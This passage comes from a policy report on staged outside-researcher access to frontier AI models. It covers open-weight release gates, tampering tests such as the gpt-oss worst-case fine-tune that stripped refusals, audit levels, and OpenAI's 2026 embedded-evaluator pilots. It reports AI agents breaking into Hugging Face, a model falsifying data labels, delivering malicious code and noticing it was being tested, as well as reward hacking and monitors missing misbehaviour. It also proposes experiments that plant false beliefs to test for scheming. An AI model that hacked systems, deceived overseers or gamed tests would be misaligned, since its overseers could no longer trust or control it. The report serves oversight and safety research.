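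The LLaMA leak is strong evidence that sending weights to hundreds of researchers does not keep access controlled. It is much weaker evidence against giving them to a government institute that keeps one copy on offline machines, since Meta chose recipients mainly by affiliation and let them store the weights themselves. A developer that plans to send out many copies should assume that the model will become public, as Stable Diffusion did, and apply the evidence standard for public release. If the model can't meet that standard, researchers can work on the developer's premises or in a secure enclave instead.

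### Testing the worst version: gpt-oss

Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, so the developer has to test how dangerous retraining could make it. OpenAI made the clearest public attempt at this before it released the gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the larger model, which has about 120 billion parameters, to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

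They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a similar model from scratch. They worked in two stages:

1. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and its general abilities survived.
2. They trained it further in each dangerous field. For biology, they taught it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

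They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight Chinese models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

| Test of the retrained gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
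| OpenAI's biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the best, by small margins on several tests |
| Biology tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Similar on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | 3 points worse | Not tested |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored 0% without hints | Not tested |

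The extra hacking training made little difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Other ways of drawing out its abilities, including training it on a stronger model's successful attempts, added at most four percentage points. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training.

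OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the outside review. METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang saw an early draft and some unpublished details of the method, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the urgent ones. For example, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting based on protocols not available online.

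OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations. It didn't run every test with a method that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little gain. It kept a biology test in its thresholds, although a reviewer wanted it removed because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. And it declined to rescore closed models with their refusals counted as failures, since they rarely refused the mostly harmless questions in its tests.

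The last refusal leaves an important gap in the comparison with o3, because a criminal may prefer an open model that answers questions a closed one refuses, even if the closed one is more capable. Harmless questions can't measure that advantage, so the comparison shows how capable gpt-oss was but not how much more useful it would be to someone with bad intentions.

As evidence for a gate, the study does well on three of the four tests for a good criterion. OpenAI had defined the High threshold beforehand, the experiment tested what people could do after release, and the model could realistically have failed, since OpenAI had just started treating another of its products as High in biology. The study is weak on the fourth test, the independence of the checker. SecureBio helped run some of the tests, but OpenAI ran most of them, and its own advisory group made the judgement.

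Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival open models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, which errs on the side of caution. But they warn that their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and further training on the dangerous material filtered out of the original data might have made the model more capable. These limits matter more here than at other gates. A developer can retest a hosted model when someone invents a better technique and close the tier if the model fails, but the result for gpt-oss has to hold up against every technique people develop while copies are still in use.

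### Keeping an ability out

If safety training is so easy to remove, a developer might do better to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats.

Their filter first picked out documents that contained at least two terms from a list of key terms, such as the names of pathogens. A small classifier then checked whether each of these documents was about a dangerous topic. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document picked out in the first step, which was 8–9% of all documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

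O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing material by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. This took up to 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights using a small batch of text. The filtered models remained resistant throughout, whereas earlier safeguards, added after training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of the best of these earlier safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when the fine-tuning data was harmless encyclopedia text.

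Filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped with this, so it complements filtering, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

The results also don't show that the ability is permanently gone. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think good training data would be the greater obstacle, since the relatively harmless dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. Their models were also small, and the tests were multiple-choice questions about facts, which are a limited measure of whether a model could help with a real weapon.

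OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The models are too different for a direct comparison, but a developer that wants a model to lack an ability probably has to remove nearly all of the relevant training data. Filtering may also work better for facts about pathogens than for hacking, which relies on the same programming skills that make a model useful.

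### Marginal risk

The case for releasing gpt-oss rested partly on the High threshold and partly on Wallace and colleagues' argument that the model added little to what people could already do with other open models. Kapoor and colleagues set out this kind of argument, about marginal risk, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). If an open model only offers what people can already get easily elsewhere, withholding it protects nobody. Also in 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology policy, concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights. According to MAIAM, it also recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor models and act as they became more capable.

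Measuring marginal risk is sensible, because a judgement that ignores existing tools could block a harmless release. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose developers may publish any model that scores at most 3 points higher than the best open model on a test of dangerous abilities. Eight releases within this limit could raise the best open model's score by 24 points.

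The baseline changed during the gpt-oss study. OpenAI first compared its model mainly with DeepSeek R1, which it beat on SecureBio's tests. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out, and OpenAI concluded that they were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. Its model now looked like less of an advance, though it hadn't changed. Wallace and colleagues recognise the danger and recommend considering absolute risk as well, so that a series of small steps doesn't take open models past the High threshold.

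One developer can't impose an absolute limit on the others, and some have strong commercial reasons to publish. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own computers. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, withholding the weights achieves little beyond a delay.

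The comparison should also cover how easily people can use each model. If two models get the same score, but one needs as much hardware as Kimi K3 and the other runs on a single machine, releasing the smaller one gives the ability to many more people. Comparisons with a closed model should account for its developer's continued power to monitor users and block accounts. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

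### How far behind open models are

The gap between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how much sooner a release would make capabilities openly available. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability.

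In October 2026, however, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If a leading company published its best model's weights today, general abilities might spread about three months sooner, but hacking abilities might spread sooner by twice as long. A developer worried about a particular harm should use the gap for the abilities that could cause it.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4–6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8–10 months behind on those with private questions. One likely explanation is that public questions end up in training data. A short gap on public tests may therefore make a release look less significant than it is.

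These gaps also limit how long a closed developer's caution can protect anyone. If a company keeps a model behind an API because the model is good at hacking, defenders may have about half a year before similar abilities are available without monitoring. Open-weight developers often leave much less time between opening the API and releasing the weights. Moonshot opened the API for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Those twelve days are well short of the Code of Practice's 20 business days.

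### What open weights make possible

Much of the best evidence about access comes from open models, including the lie-detection experiments by Goyal and colleagues and the tampering tests by Che and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues published their own filtered and unfiltered models so that others can study how missing knowledge appears inside a network. None of these teams needed a developer's approval for work that might embarrass the developer.

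Independence from the developer also keeps results reproducible, because the developer cannot withdraw a downloaded model the way OpenAI withdrew GPT-3.5. Many more people can look for faults, including regulators, civil society groups and researchers a developer would never have chosen. People can also use an open model for purposes other than research, such as running it where sensitive data must stay on the premises or adapting it to a language that large companies neglect.

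These benefits are unevenly spread because, as *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* points out, many people lack the computers to run an open model and the data and expertise to use it well. And when someone finds a flaw, each person running a copy still has to choose to install the corrected version.

Scientists can test many ideas about honesty or interpretability on models less capable than the frontier, and they could do some of the remaining work by studying a frontier model's internals through an interface the developer hosts. But some problems may appear only in the most capable models, and a hosted interface lets the developer decide who studies them. A developer that withholds the weights for safety reasons therefore has a stronger duty to offer deep access through such an interface and to let someone else help choose who gets it.

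### Two sets of criteria

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Z.AI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. Developers can use it to decide whether to publish a model. MAIAM instead sorts models into three tiers by who should have access: learning, research and development, and frontier systems.

| | Open-weight framework | MAIAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts | Where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after retraining, and how well society can cope | Capability, autonomy, the stakes in its field of use, and its purpose and safety record |
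| How the factors combine | An overall judgement | The strictest tier that any one factor points to |
| Who decides | The developer, with an outside audit if the model exceeds the closed frontier | Preferably an independent body |
| Possible outcomes | Green: publish. Yellow: restrict or stage access. Red: suspend release | Learning: open weights. Research: open or gated. Frontier: no public download |
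| Tampering tests | Necessary before release | A model with removable safeguards gets the narrowest access in its tier, or moves up a tier |

MAIAM and the framework would treat Kimi K3.1 Pro very differently. Willison reports that when the model came out, the testing company Artificial Analysis scored it above GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. MAIAM would class it as a frontier system and rule out public download. The framework would allow publication if the remaining risk were acceptable even after malicious retraining.

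The framework deals better with the irreversibility of release, because its assessment covers what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights and whether society's defences could cope with the result. But it sets no pass thresholds, and outsiders would find it hard to challenge an "overall judgement" by a developer that wants to publish. It also recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. This brings back the shifting baseline, since a dangerous model would qualify for lighter checks as closed models improve, without becoming any safer. Fixed red lines limit this problem only if developers test for them every time.

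MAIAM's rule is clearer and harder to argue around, but it is blunt. A model that can work for long periods with little supervision moves towards the frontier tier even if it isn't especially capable, and a great many agents could now fit that description. Autonomy also depends partly on software that users add after downloading the model. MAIAM acknowledges that it can't do much about developers in countries that don't adopt it, and expects to make the spread of frontier weights rarer and more costly rather than stop it.

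### A weights gate for Heron

A developer can combine the useful parts of both by setting an absolute limit and a relative one, and requiring the model to pass both. For Heron, the invented model that completes 30 of 40 hacking tasks after a little fine-tuning, the gate might look like this:

- **Absolute limit:** An outside team with a million-dollar computing budget retrains Heron for three months. No version completes more than 10 of the 40 tasks.
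- **Relative limit:** No version completes more than 2 tasks beyond the best open model that is about as cheap to run, after the team has retrained that model in the same way.
- **Margin:** The developer sets the absolute limit well below the level it considers dangerous, because attackers will have years to improve on the team's methods.

Heron fails immediately. More refusal training wouldn't help, since the team would remove it. The developer could train a new version without the hacking material, publish a smaller, less capable model, or withhold the weights and give more researchers hosted access to the internals.

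Suppose that seven months later a rival publishes an open model that also completes 30 tasks. Heron would pass the relative limit but still fail the absolute one. The developer shouldn't raise the absolute limit just because someone else has crossed it. A second such model could be cheaper to run or easier to retrain, and would make the first harder to contain. Better defences would be a good reason to raise the limit, for instance if software makers delivered fixes so quickly that the attacks Heron can produce no longer worked on most computers.

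## Deciding, recording and reversing a step

A limit like Heron's is useful only if someone can enforce it when the developer would rather ignore it. Four bodies could plausibly have that authority.

| Who decides | What they know | What they stand to gain | What others can hold them to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's staff | The most about the model, its security and past incidents | Useful research and good publicity, or less embarrassment if they refuse | The company's published policy and its contracts |
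| The developer's board | Mostly what the staff tell it | The company's profits and long-term reputation | Directors' legal duties, mainly to the company |
| An independent panel | What the developer and the applicant submit | Little directly, but it may want to please its funder | Its charter and published reasons |
| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Credit for preventing accidents, but little for useful research | Courts and elected politicians |

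At present, the developer's staff usually decide what access outside researchers get. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member firms use outside assessments "where appropriate". A developer can also control investigations of its own failures. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report.

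A board can overrule staff who are eager to launch a product, but it needs its own source of information. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, a safety committee on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and an Irish subsidiary whose board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. All three are part of OpenAI's corporate structure. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to let evaluators speak to the board promptly and without filtering.

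The independent panel could be the same review board that judges individual applicants. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, and that body could also support the panel. But the panel would depend on the developer for technical facts, and its members wouldn't be on duty if a test escaped containment overnight.

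Dividing the work therefore makes sense. The developer's security staff can stop anything immediately, the panel decides applications and appeals, and the board opens a gate only after seeing the checker's report. Access to the weights should require approval from both the board and the panel, because nobody can correct a mistaken approval. A regulator can inspect the records and step in if the others fail.

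### From application to decision

Suppose the board has opened Heron's fine-tuning gate to university groups, and a laboratory applies for twelve weeks of access to test whether a new training method makes the model more honest. The procedure might run as follows (the time limits are illustrative).

1. **Application.** The laboratory states its question, the permissions it needs, why a shallower tier won't do, and how it will protect the training data and results.
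2. **Evidence file.** The developer adds the gate's test results, the laboratory's security check and any incidents in similar projects. The laboratory can see the file, except for details that would help an attacker, and correct mistakes.
3. **Decision.** Within 20 business days, the panel approves the project, approves it with conditions or refuses it. It gives a reason for each criterion the laboratory failed and says what would change the answer.
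4. **Appeal.** The laboratory has 20 business days to appeal to panel members who took no part in the first decision. They have another 20 to decide.
5. **Record.** The panel publishes the outcome, the main reason and the time taken.

The rule for a missed deadline matters as much as the deadline itself. If the panel runs late, automatic approval would be reckless for fine-tuning or access to internals, but automatic refusal would let a developer block access by supplying the file slowly. A late case could instead go straight to the appeal members, with the delay and its cause entered in the public record.

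*Audit Cards* (2025) offers a good template for the test results in the file. The template covers who ran the evaluation, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they protected the evaluation's integrity, and how others reviewed it. It also includes obsolescence criteria, which state when the result stops being valid. Without this information, a panel that reads "the model passed" can't tell whether the testers had three days or three months to test it.

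The developer may refuse to put something in the file. Brundage and colleagues recommend quick, independent mediation of disputes over access to information. If a company still refuses without a good reason, they think auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors sometimes do. In a gate decision, a claim the checker couldn't verify would then count as unproven, so withholding evidence would never help to open a tier.

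### A public record of refusals

Outsiders usually learn about approved projects when the researchers publish, but they don't learn about refusals that way. Suppose a developer receives 40 applications for fine-tuning in a year and refuses 12. That total could look reasonable even if the developer refused 6 of the 10 groups that had previously criticised it (60%) and only 6 of the other 30 (20%), a difference it should explain.

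A higher refusal rate among critics doesn't prove that the developer is punishing them, because they may have asked for riskier permissions. The record should therefore list the tier, the permissions requested, the reason for any refusal and the result of any appeal. Applicants may not want their names published, so the panel could compare critics with other applicants confidentially and publish only the totals.

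Some of the evidence will also have to stay confidential. For audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board, the relevant executives and sometimes regulators. The company can publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. The same arrangement would work for a gate, since the public needs to know that a download cap failed but not how to get round it.

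### How much a result can support

The file should also show whether the evaluators were independent and how far their access supports their conclusions. AEF-1, a standard that Stosz and colleagues wrote for the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025, deals mainly with independence. Its full title calls the requirements "minimum operating conditions". The main ones include:

- The developer doesn't control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and payment doesn't depend on the findings.
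- The evaluator chooses its own methods and criteria for success.
- The evaluator has "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", in the words that Charnock and colleagues quote.
- The evaluator discloses who it is, possible conflicts of interest, what it tested, and any limits on access or publication.

AEF-1 doesn't prescribe an access tier because the access an evaluator needs depends on what it claims. Queries may be enough to measure how often Heron refuses harmful requests, but they can't establish what its activations represent. An evaluator with shallow access can therefore meet AEF-1 if it draws only the conclusions that access can support.

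AEF-1's checks on independence have gaps. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that the checklist question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor, which leaves out people who have just left the developer or hope to join it. METR could answer "No" for its assessment of Anthropic before the company's stock market launch, although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The journal *PNAS* considers competing interests from the previous 48 months. A panel using AEF-1 should add questions about recent work, job offers and close relatives.

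The table sets out what an audit at each of Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels can support, with their example conclusions shortened.

| Level | Typical access and time | Example conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions, with logits, chain of thought and switchable filters; weeks to a few months | Three weeks of API tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
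| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to key systems, sample logs, decision records and staff interviews; months | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release gate | Problems in systems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, with authority to examine anything; several years | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring, or collusion between several parties |
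| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections; continuous | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Completely new methods of evasion |

The last column is the most useful for a gate decision. For example, an AAL-1 audit finding that Heron's filters hold can support opening the query tier if the testers attacked the filters hard enough. It can't support a claim that staff promptly delete dangerous fine-tuned copies, because at AAL-1 the auditor relies mostly on the company's account of what happens in practice. The panel would need direct evidence for that claim, such as deletion logs or a test with planted copies.

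The levels cover a whole company, so a team could study every activation in Heron for a month without reaching a high level. Because many gates depend on a narrower claim about one service, the panel should record the level, the exact permissions and the claim together.

Higher levels are also expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000–$600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026, they thought that AAL-1 was already achievable and that, with enough investment, AAL-2 could be by mid-year. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. If a developer promised not to open a tier without "treaty-grade" assurance, the tier would in effect stay closed.

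### Stepping back down

A developer should decide in advance which events suspend access and how much they suspend.

| Event | What closes first | What reopens it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A test reaches an outside system | Network access for every project in the same environment | The host fixes the fault, and a supervised attempt to escape fails |
| A laboratory fails a security check | That laboratory's account | The laboratory passes a new check |
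| The developer releases a new model version | The new version, at every tier where the old evidence no longer applies | The checker repeats the affected tests |
| A new elicitation method takes the model past a gate's fail mark | New admissions, and projects that could use the method | The developer blocks the method, and the checker tests the tier again |

Version numbers alone are a poor guide to when a model has changed. Brundage and colleagues warn that a new tool, a looser filter threshold or a change in which model handles a request can materially alter the risk. OpenAI's framework also treats further training, riskier integrations and serious incidents as possible reasons to update its risk report. A host can monitor such changes automatically and flag the gates they affect, but it shouldn't suspend projects over trivial edits, such as a corrected typo in the system prompt.

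Stopping access should be much easier than restoring it. The researcher, the host's duty engineer and the developer's security lead should each be able to end a run without asking anyone. A mistaken stop delays the researcher by a few hours or days, but waiting for a committee could leave a model inside someone else's computer system for hours. A regulator may be able to order a wider suspension, but it will rarely act quickly enough to stop a single run.

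This power also needs limits, or a developer could avoid a decision by extending an emergency suspension indefinitely. The rules could require the person who stops a project to record the reason within one business day, and the panel to review it within ten. After that, the suspension would continue only if the panel found that a stated trigger still applied. Everyone affected should be told which permission was suspended, why, and what has to happen before it is restored.

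A suspension shouldn't shut out the people who have to test the fix. If someone finds a way to make Heron complete 12 hacking tasks through the ordinary query interface, the developer should block the method for most users but let a few evaluators keep working in a sealed environment.

### Studies already under way

An abrupt suspension can ruin months of work, especially if the developer deletes the model version or the fine-tuned copies. The developer should preserve the model, the researcher's code and the partial results when it closes a tier, unless keeping them would itself be dangerous. An independent party could hold a copy of anything the developer might be tempted to delete.

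After access is reduced, some projects can continue at a shallower tier or in a safer place. A laboratory that loses remote access to activations after a security failure might finish its measurements on the developer's premises. One that loses internet access might replace live websites with simulated ones and report that the conditions changed partway through. If neither is possible, the developer should extend the project by at least the time lost and cover the cost of repeating interrupted runs.

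Researchers should keep the right to publish what they found before the suspension, with a short delay for dangerous details. If a faulty test produced the results, the researchers should report the fault too. Discarding all the findings would hide evidence about both the model and the controls.

If a model version is old but not unsafe, researchers can keep studying it after a successor comes out, because the safety evidence for it still applies. The successor starts with its deeper tiers closed. Letting research on the old version continue also makes it harder for the developer to end an embarrassing study by releasing an update.

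### Revoking access after an unwelcome finding

A developer may revoke access because a project has become dangerous or embarrassing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found no major foundation model developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

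The two reasons can be hard to separate, because the most unwelcome findings are often about security. Suppose the laboratory studying honesty discovers that Heron's fine-tuning service accepts hacking data disguised as cooking recipes, and the developer closes the service the next day. That is what a responsible developer should do, even though the timing looks suspicious.

It would be different if the developer removed only that laboratory and left the service open to everyone else. The weakness would remain, and the only thing gone would be the people who reported it. A panel reviewing a revocation can ask:

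- Did the developer list this trigger before the finding?
- Does the restriction apply to everyone who creates the same risk?
- Would it actually reduce that risk?
- Has the developer treated similar behaviour in the same way when the results were flattering?

A laboratory that broke a security rule can't keep its access just because it also found something important. But the panel should check whether others broke the same rule without punishment, and whether a milder response, such as moving the laboratory's work to the developer's premises, would have been enough. Whatever the panel decides, the finding should still go to the board and the checker.

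The Code of Practice's ban on retaliation gives some protection here, and a safe harbour could add more. Brundage and colleagues want one that protects researchers from losing access, provided they follow responsible disclosure rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter adds that embedded evaluators need funding that will continue even if their conclusions are unflattering.

A developer can retaliate less obviously by declining to renew a researcher's access. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address developers using future access to influence current evaluations. A panel can reduce this influence by deciding renewals itself, under the same criteria as first applications, and by including non-renewals in the public record of refusals. It can't remove the company's influence entirely, because an evaluator may also hope for a job or a contract there.

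### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest access powers of the laws considered here. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these aren't enough to assess compliance, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

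The wording is broad enough to support requests for more than ordinary queries, but it doesn't list activations, fine-tuning or weights, or specify when each is necessary. The Commission could start enforcing these rules in August 2026. It can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, it can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

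These powers belong to the Commission, so a university laboratory can't use Article 92 to demand access for its own study, although its staff might serve as appointed experts. The Code of Practice is more specific about kinds of access but leaves developers to judge what is appropriate. The AI Office is still working on the details, and in its *Call for participants* the Commission seeks expert input on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk.

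California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply by reporting that outside evaluators could only query the model, or that no outside evaluators were involved.

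SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it defines these incidents too narrowly for the definition to determine when to suspend research access. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Goyal and colleagues report that the Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger mandatory reporting either. A staged-access regime needs to record and act on many incidents that Californian developers aren't legally required to report.

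New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither requirement determines how deeply outsiders may examine a model.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. This guarantees an outside review, which SB 53 doesn't. But requiring an audit doesn't in itself give the auditor access to the model's internals. An auditor could rely largely on documents and interviews to check whether a company followed its own policy, but would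 need much deeper access to check a claim about what is hidden in the model.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a bill in Congress, so it doesn't yet bind anyone. Goyal and colleagues note that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier companies. Auditors will still have to negotiate their access with the company they are auditing unless such a law also specifies what they may see and do, or names someone to settle their disagreements with the company.

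## A test case: the embedded assessments of 2026

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies promised outside evaluators more access than most had ever negotiated. These embedded evaluators would work inside a company and use many of the same systems as its staff. OpenAI announced its first four pilots in November. The pilots are a useful test of staged access because OpenAI is giving a few trusted groups deep access now and has promised at least one of them more later.

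### From a break-in to a pledge

The pledges came after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face. The only outside investigation of the attack was narrow, and the researchers couldn't query the main model involved.

The investigators could study what that model had done, but they couldn't run experiments on it to find out why. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes several experiments, including two that require fine-tuning. One would train the model on invented documents until it believed that, under a new law, hacking an outside company leads to an investigation of the model and possibly its deletion, then test whether it still attacked. The other would teach the model that its grader rewards one action while a different action would get it deployed, then see which it chose.

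Testing the finished model before release would not have caught the problem either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the incident arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every place the model runs.

Evaluation awareness also limits what short tests can show. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* summarises an early-September test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Apollo had a near-final version for three days and could read its chain of thought on two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41–51% of samples it also said that it might be in a test, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either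 way. Astra often tried to deliver malicious code in Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated hacking exercises.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September. An open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum links to statements by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

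Altman's phrase "employee-like access" is vague, because a new engineer and a head of safety can see very different things. OpenAI didn't clarify it at first. On 22 September it promised to let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no access terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

### What evaluators asked for

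The Forum published its letter six days after Altman's pledge. Its signatories want evaluators to have the same access as a company's "highly privileged employees". They define this access as the systems, data, tools and physical spaces available to senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, plus candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. Companies could withhold sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

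According to the letter, an evaluator also shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the company. The company should host several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff. It could ask for redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.

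GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published three days later, is more specific about what to examine. It recommends starting with how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. It calls for continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate problems. GovAI also argues that embedding evaluators can make deep access more secure, which fits the case for having them work on the developer's premises instead of giving them a copy of the model.

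Apollo Research, which wants evaluators to test developers' safety claims, warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. An evaluator could read every log and still make no difference if the company had already decided to continue whatever the result.

In its own principles, also published on 22 September, OpenAI broadly agreed with the evaluators on what needed checking. Constantin reports that OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence in its safety cases holds up, whether staff followed the conditions those cases set, and whether training rewards deception or reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model). The harder negotiations were about how much the evaluators would see and who would control what they published.

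### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire is an interpretability company.

| Evaluator | Question | Planned access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, records of training interventions, monitoring systems, some staff |
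| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | A handful of models with raw chain of thought, selected tests, many past transcripts, safety case documents |
| METR | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its monitors miss? | Samples of checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run |
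| Goodfire | What do the model's internals reveal about problems during training? | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own platform |

(A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through training.)

Much of this goes beyond the six tiers, which describe what a researcher can do with a model. Apollo, for example, needs to know what OpenAI rewarded during training, which it couldn't learn by querying or fine-tuning the model. In June, METR relied on API access to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol and received OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about key safety claims. Now it can look for problems in the training records and, within the agreed scope, set its own priorities. Goodfire may be among the first outside groups to get white-box access to a closed model.

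#### Transluce's terms

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in detail. Its staff have six weeks on site, starting in early December. The models they can access include at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and they can run some of their own tests and tools. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks.

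Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This is close to the public record of refusals that a staged regime needs, although it covers only one evaluator.

OpenAI approves each staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee if the usual route fails.

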